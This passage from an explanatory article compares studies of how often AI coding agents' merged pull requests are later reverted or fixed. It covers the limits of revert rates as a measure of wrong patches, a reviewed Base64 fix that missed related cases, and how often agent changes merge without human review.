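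Xia and Miller's study makes it more likely that the difference in the AIDev study is real, and it covers more recent agents. One weakness is that a bug-fix commit often changes lines that were not at fault. For example, a developer who fixes a bug by adding an argument to a function also has to edit every line that calls the function. Xia and Miller also recognised agents' commits by their signatures, so they counted unsigned agent code as human.

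Neither study can show how many wrong patches reviewers approved. Even if every verified fix in the AIDev study repaired a wrong patch, 3.68% is far below the tenth to a third of passing agent patches that audits have found to be wrong. The figures are not directly comparable, because most of the merged changes were not bug fixes. Thirty days is also a short time to find a fault that the tests missed. The leap-year patch, for example, might go unnoticed until someone born on 29 February 2000 tried to enter their birthday.

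### Three reverts in 535 merges

Microsoft has published a detailed account of dotnet/runtime, the core repository of its .NET programming platform. Between May 2025 and March 2026, the project merged 535 pull requests by GitHub's Copilot coding agent and later reverted 3 of them (0.6%). It reverted 33 of the other 4,251 pull requests merged in that period (0.8%). Stephen Toub, the engineer who wrote the account, calls the difference statistically meaningless and says only that he sees no red flags in the data.

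The record contains only three reverts, too few to provide much evidence against the AIDev study. The odds ratio is about 0.7, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.2 to 2.4, so agents' changes could be less than half as likely as others to need reverting, or more than twice as likely.

The two groups of changes were also very different. A maintainer had to ask for each of the agent's pull requests, and maintainers learned to choose well-defined tasks. They largely avoided giving the agent code for Windows and other systems on which it could not test. About two-thirds of the lines in its merged changes were in tests, where a mistake is less likely to break the product. People kept more of the complicated work. The other 4,251 merges also included 666 by bots, most of them apparently dependency updates.

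The project also filtered and repaired the agent's work before merging it. Of the agent's pull requests that had been merged or closed, 67.9% had been merged, compared with 87.1% for Microsoft's own developers. People added commits to 52% of the agent's merged pull requests. The agent's merged pull requests received a median of 10 comments, compared with 7 for those that people wrote. The 0.6% therefore comes from a project where experienced maintainers chose the tasks, read the results and rewrote some of the code. It is encouraging for teams that can work the same way, but it is not evidence about agents in projects with less supervision.

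Toub found the reverts by searching for merged pull requests that had "revert" in the title and mentioned an earlier pull request. As he notes, this misses changes that the team undid in some other way. It also misses faults that the team fixed without undoing the change.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, each active developer was opening about 2.1 times as many pull requests per month as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

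The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly across the company, and a developer's own share did not rise after they started using AI tools.

This measure differs from Microsoft's. He and colleagues counted how many pull requests were reverts, not how many merged pull requests the company later reverted. The two measures can give different results when output is growing. If a company merges 1,000 changes in one month and 2,000 in the next, and always reverts 2% of its changes a month after merging them, it makes 20 reverts in the second month, only about 1% of that month's pull requests. The company they studied grew much more slowly, so the distortion was probably small, but He and colleagues list it among their reasons for caution.

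The study also found that pull requests with the AI label were about six percentage points less likely to be reverts than other pull requests by the same author in the same month. This finding is about which pull requests undo earlier changes, so it doesn't show that the company reverted AI-written code less often. The simplest explanation may be that developers don't need an agent to undo a change.

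He and colleagues estimate from the model that, at the level of AI use reached in April 2026, developers were opening 1.8 times as many pull requests as before, but 2.6 times as many bug fixes. The additional fixes could be for old bugs that nobody had time for earlier, or for new bugs in AI-written code. The researchers could not tell which, because they had no access to the company's bug reports. They found that authors were not especially likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within one or two weeks of merging an AI-labelled change, but they consider this test only suggestive because they did not know which files each fix changed.

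He and colleagues interpret their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They don't rule out a gradual one, or faults that caused no revert.

### Revert rates that count something else

Oukay, Begoug and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Code Doesn't Stick* that 2.66% of 33,580 agent pull requests contained at least one reverting commit. This is different from the share of agents' changes that projects merged and later undid.

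A reverting commit may undo an earlier commit in the same pull request. For example, an agent might add `year % 100 != 0`, revert that commit after a reviewer objects, and then write the full rule. The pull request would count towards the 2.66% even though the reviewer caught the mistake before the merge. If a project instead merged the faulty version and reverted it a week later in a new pull request, the original pull request would contain no reverting commit. The 33,580 pull requests also appear to include some that projects never merged.

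The share was 0.7% for OpenAI Codex and 7.6% for GitHub Copilot. In the projects that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied, the median merged pull request had one commit if it came from Codex and four if it came from Copilot. A pull request with a single commit has no earlier commit to undo, so much of this gap may come from how often the agents commit their work.

Oukay and colleagues examined 500 reverting commits by hand to find out why changes were reverted. Of the reasons they found, 22.33% were side effects and needlessly complicated code, 22.13% were code that did not work correctly, 17.71% were about code quality, and 12.47% were about dependencies. Even genuine reverts are therefore often made for reasons other than a wrong result.

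*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) reports much higher rates. For each merged pull request, Kraishan took the file with the most changes and searched the messages of commits to it over the next 90 days for signs of a revert. By this measure, projects reverted 11.5% of pull requests by people, 6.1% of those by Codex and 14.5% of those by Devin.

The human rate is about 14 times the rate for other changes at dotnet/runtime, and the definition of a revert probably explains most of the difference. If anyone reverted any change to a frequently changed file, every pull request that had mainly changed that file in the previous 90 days could count as reverted. The comparison between agents and people is also uneven, because the human pull requests came only from 810 repositories where agents also worked, while the agents' came from 2,807. If files in the additional repositories changed less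 often, that alone would make the agents' rates look better.

Codex has the lowest revert rate in Kraishan's study but the highest rate of verified fixes in the AIDev study, at 5.5%, compared with 3.7% for Devin. A reader of only one study could draw the wrong conclusion about which agent's changes cause less trouble.

| Study | What counts | Agents | People or others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | a later pull request repairs the merged change within 30 days | 3.68% | 2.34% |
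| Microsoft | a later pull request with "revert" in its title names the merged change | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| Kraishan | a commit message on the most-changed file looks like a revert within 90 days | 6.1% to 14.5%, depending on the agent | 11.5% |
| Oukay and colleagues | the pull request itself contains a reverting commit | 2.66% | not studied |

### Why reverts miss most wrong patches

A wrong patch adds to a project's revert rate only if somebody finds the fault and the project then decides to undo the whole change. Let *q* be the share of merged patches that are wrong, *f* the chance that somebody finds the fault during the study, and *u* the chance that the project responds with a revert. The share of merged patches that are both wrong and reverted is then:

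*q* × *f* × *u*

A low revert rate is compatible with very different numbers of wrong patches. If 10% of merged patches are wrong, people find a fifth of those in time, and the project reverts 30% of the ones they find, the revert rate is 0.6%. The rate is also 0.6% if 30% of merged patches are wrong, people find a tenth of those in time, and the project reverts 20% of the ones they find.

Both *f* and *u* are probably low for overfitting patches. Projects often revert a change quickly when it breaks the build or makes tests fail, but an overfitting patch has already passed the tests. Reverting a bug fix also brings back the original bug. A developer who learned that the leap-year patch was wrong about 2000 would probably add the missing exception, because a revert would make the code treat 1900 as a leap year again.

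Some faults remain in the code and nobody reacts to them. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) looked for such problems in 1,210 agent-written bug fixes merged into Python projects. They ran SonarQube, which searches code for suspicious patterns, on each project before and after the fix and recorded the new warnings.

By their counts, 190 of the fixes (16%) introduced at least one warning. Of the 1,190 new warnings, 1,059 concerned maintainability, such as repeated text or overcomplicated functions. Only 48 were possible bugs, but SonarQube gave 41 of those its highest severity rating. In 23 of the 48, the code called a function with the wrong number of arguments. In Python this normally causes an error when the line runs, so a project's tests could miss it only if they never ran that line.

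These warnings are not confirmed faults, and a few pull requests produced many of them. One fix by Cursor accounted for 233. The study also did not compare these fixes with ones that people wrote. SonarQube does not check calendar rules, so it would find no bug in the leap-year patch. The count of 48 possible bugs is therefore weak evidence of how many of the 1,210 fixes were overfitting, but it shows that a merged fix can contain a suspected new bug even if it has not been reverted.

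### A reviewed fix that missed related cases

One case in the dotnet/runtime record can be followed from the bug report to the discovery that the fix was incomplete. It concerns Base64, which represents binary data as text, using four characters for every three bytes. Decoders skip spaces in the text. A program that decodes Base64 must provide a block of memory for the result, and .NET reports an error if the block is too small.

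A member of the .NET team found that this error could occur when the block was large enough. It also occurred with small blocks if the text contained spaces. For example, `AQID` followed by four spaces is eight characters long but decodes to three bytes. Code that counts the spaces as data could calculate a decoded length of six bytes.

The developer opened an issue with an example that reproduced the bug and a comment about its likely cause. A few minutes later, Toub assigned the issue to the Copilot agent. The agent found where a condition was missing, added it and wrote a few tests. Reviewers asked for more tests, the agent supplied them, and the team merged the fix.

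The developer who had reported the bug later realised it had other variations. He reopened the issue and submitted another pull request that handled the remaining cases without changing the agent's code.

Toub calls the agent's fix correct because it solved the reported problem, and attributes the omission to the agent's tendency to do only what it is asked. The patch was still overfitting, because it passed the original and additional tests but left related inputs failing.

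The reviewers knew the project well and had asked for more evidence before approving, but the issue's example probably led everyone to focus on one version of the bug. The person who had run into the problem himself eventually found the other versions.

The team never reverted the fix, so it is not one of the three reverts in Microsoft's count. The rules in the AIDev study could have caught it only if the second pull request had changed the same file within 30 days and been in the collection.

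### Merges without a reviewer

Wrong patches may often get into a project without a reviewer, so a merge doesn't show that a reviewer approved the patch by mistake. Duma and colleagues examined 33,596 agent pull requests in AIDev and found that 61.4% had no recorded review by a person or a machine. Another 22.7% had reviews only by AI agents or other bots. In total, 84% showed no sign of a human reviewer.

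These figures include pull requests that projects rejected or left open, so the share among merged changes could differ. The researchers also counted a pull request as unreviewed if nobody left a comment, although someone may have silently read and approved the code. At dotnet/runtime, 12 of the agent's merged pull requests had no comments, but a person had approved each one.

Machine authorship does not seem to be the reason projects skip review. In repositories where both agents and people had submitted pull requests, a person visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of those from people. Most of the unreviewed changes came from the other repositories. By subtraction, about 74% of agent pull requests there had no recorded review, and about 10% had any visible human participation. Many of those repositories may be projects where one person runs the agent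 and merges its work, as the owner of wavesurfer.js did.

A human comment does not guarantee that anyone judged the code. In the shared repositories, about 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests. The researchers also counted remarks as brief as "thanks" as human review.

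Counting unreviewed merges as approvals can make reviewers look worse than they are. Suppose agents propose 100 wrong patches that pass the tests. The people running the agents merge 60 of them unread, and reviewers look at the other 40 and approve 20, which are also merged. Counting all 80 merges as approvals would give a false acceptance rate of 80%, although reviewers approved only 50% of the wrong patches they saw.

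Human review can decline as output grows, as it did at the company He and colleagues studied. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written human review comment fell from about 39% to 21%. About half of all pull requests received a human approval without any comment in both periods. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled.

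The revert rate stayed flat throughout. The automated reviewers may have caught the faults that people would have caught, or the lost human reviews may have been catching few serious faults. The company may also have merged more wrong code and repaired it without reverts, which would fit the disproportionate growth in bug fixes. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

Xia and Miller found that open-source projects that merged more changes without review had a higher maintenance burden for their agent code, by about 6% for each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of unreviewed changes. Projects that skip review may also have weaker tests or less experienced developers, so the lack of review may not be the cause.

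In the AIDev study, the effect of review is hard to separate from the difficulty of the change. Across all projects, agents' merges that later needed a verified fix had received slightly fewer review comments and less time in review than the others. When merges were compared within the same project, the pattern reversed for comments, and merges with ten times as many review items had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix. Reviewers probably comment more on difficult changes, which are also more likely to contain faults. Merges with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a fix, which fits the same explanation. To find out how many faults reviewers missed, researchers would have to compare reviewed and unreviewed merges of similar difficulty, and check the code for faults instead of waiting for a project to fix them.
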